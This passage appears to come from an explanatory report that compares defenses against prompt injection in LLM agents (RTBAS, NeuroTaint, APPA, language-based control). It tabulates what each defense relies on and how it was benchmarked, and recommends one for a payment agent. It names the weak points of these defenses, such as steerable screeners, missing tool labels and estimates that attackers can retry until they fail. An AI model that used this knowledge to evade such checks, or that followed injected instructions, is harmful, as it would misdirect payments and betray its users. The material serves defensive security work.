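This is a tougher test than most because it doesn't depend on whether a particular injection works on the model. But it covers only one of AgentDojo's four settings, and the policies blocked many legitimate tasks along with the attacks.

### Choosing between a guarantee and an estimate

The table shows what each system's protection rests on and where its developers tested it.

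| System | Kind of protection | What it relies on | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTBAS | A guarantee about which text the model reads, based on a screener's estimate of relevance | Correct labels and a screener that attackers can't steer | AgentDojo and 37 tasks by its developers |
| NeuroTaint | An estimate | Similarity thresholds and a judging model | 400 scenarios by its developers and two public benchmarks |
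| APPA | A guarantee about labels and permitted calls | Correct descriptions of tools, and a decision to trust short answers | 20 tasks by its developers and 24 public ones |
| Language-based control | A guarantee of whatever the types and library enforce | A correct library and correct policies | AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with a harsher attack by its developers |

Siddiqui and colleagues' method belongs with RTBAS, because it also estimates which inputs matter and then keeps the others away from the model.

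For payments, the company should choose one of the systems with a guarantee, because an attacker can keep trying until an estimate is wrong. Typed programs especially suit the invoice agent. It has only two tools that affect the outside world, so the library would be small, and the agent can read notes without breaking the rule about stored accounts. APPA's branches would be more useful for an assistant whose tasks vary, since the assistant's developer can't write a type for every possible rule.

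NeuroTaint could still help the other systems, which all depend on correct labels. If an audit of last month's logs connects a supplier's note to a payment that the agent treated as fully trusted, someone has probably forgotten to label a tool. The company can add the missing label, and checking a false alarm takes an employee only a few minutes.
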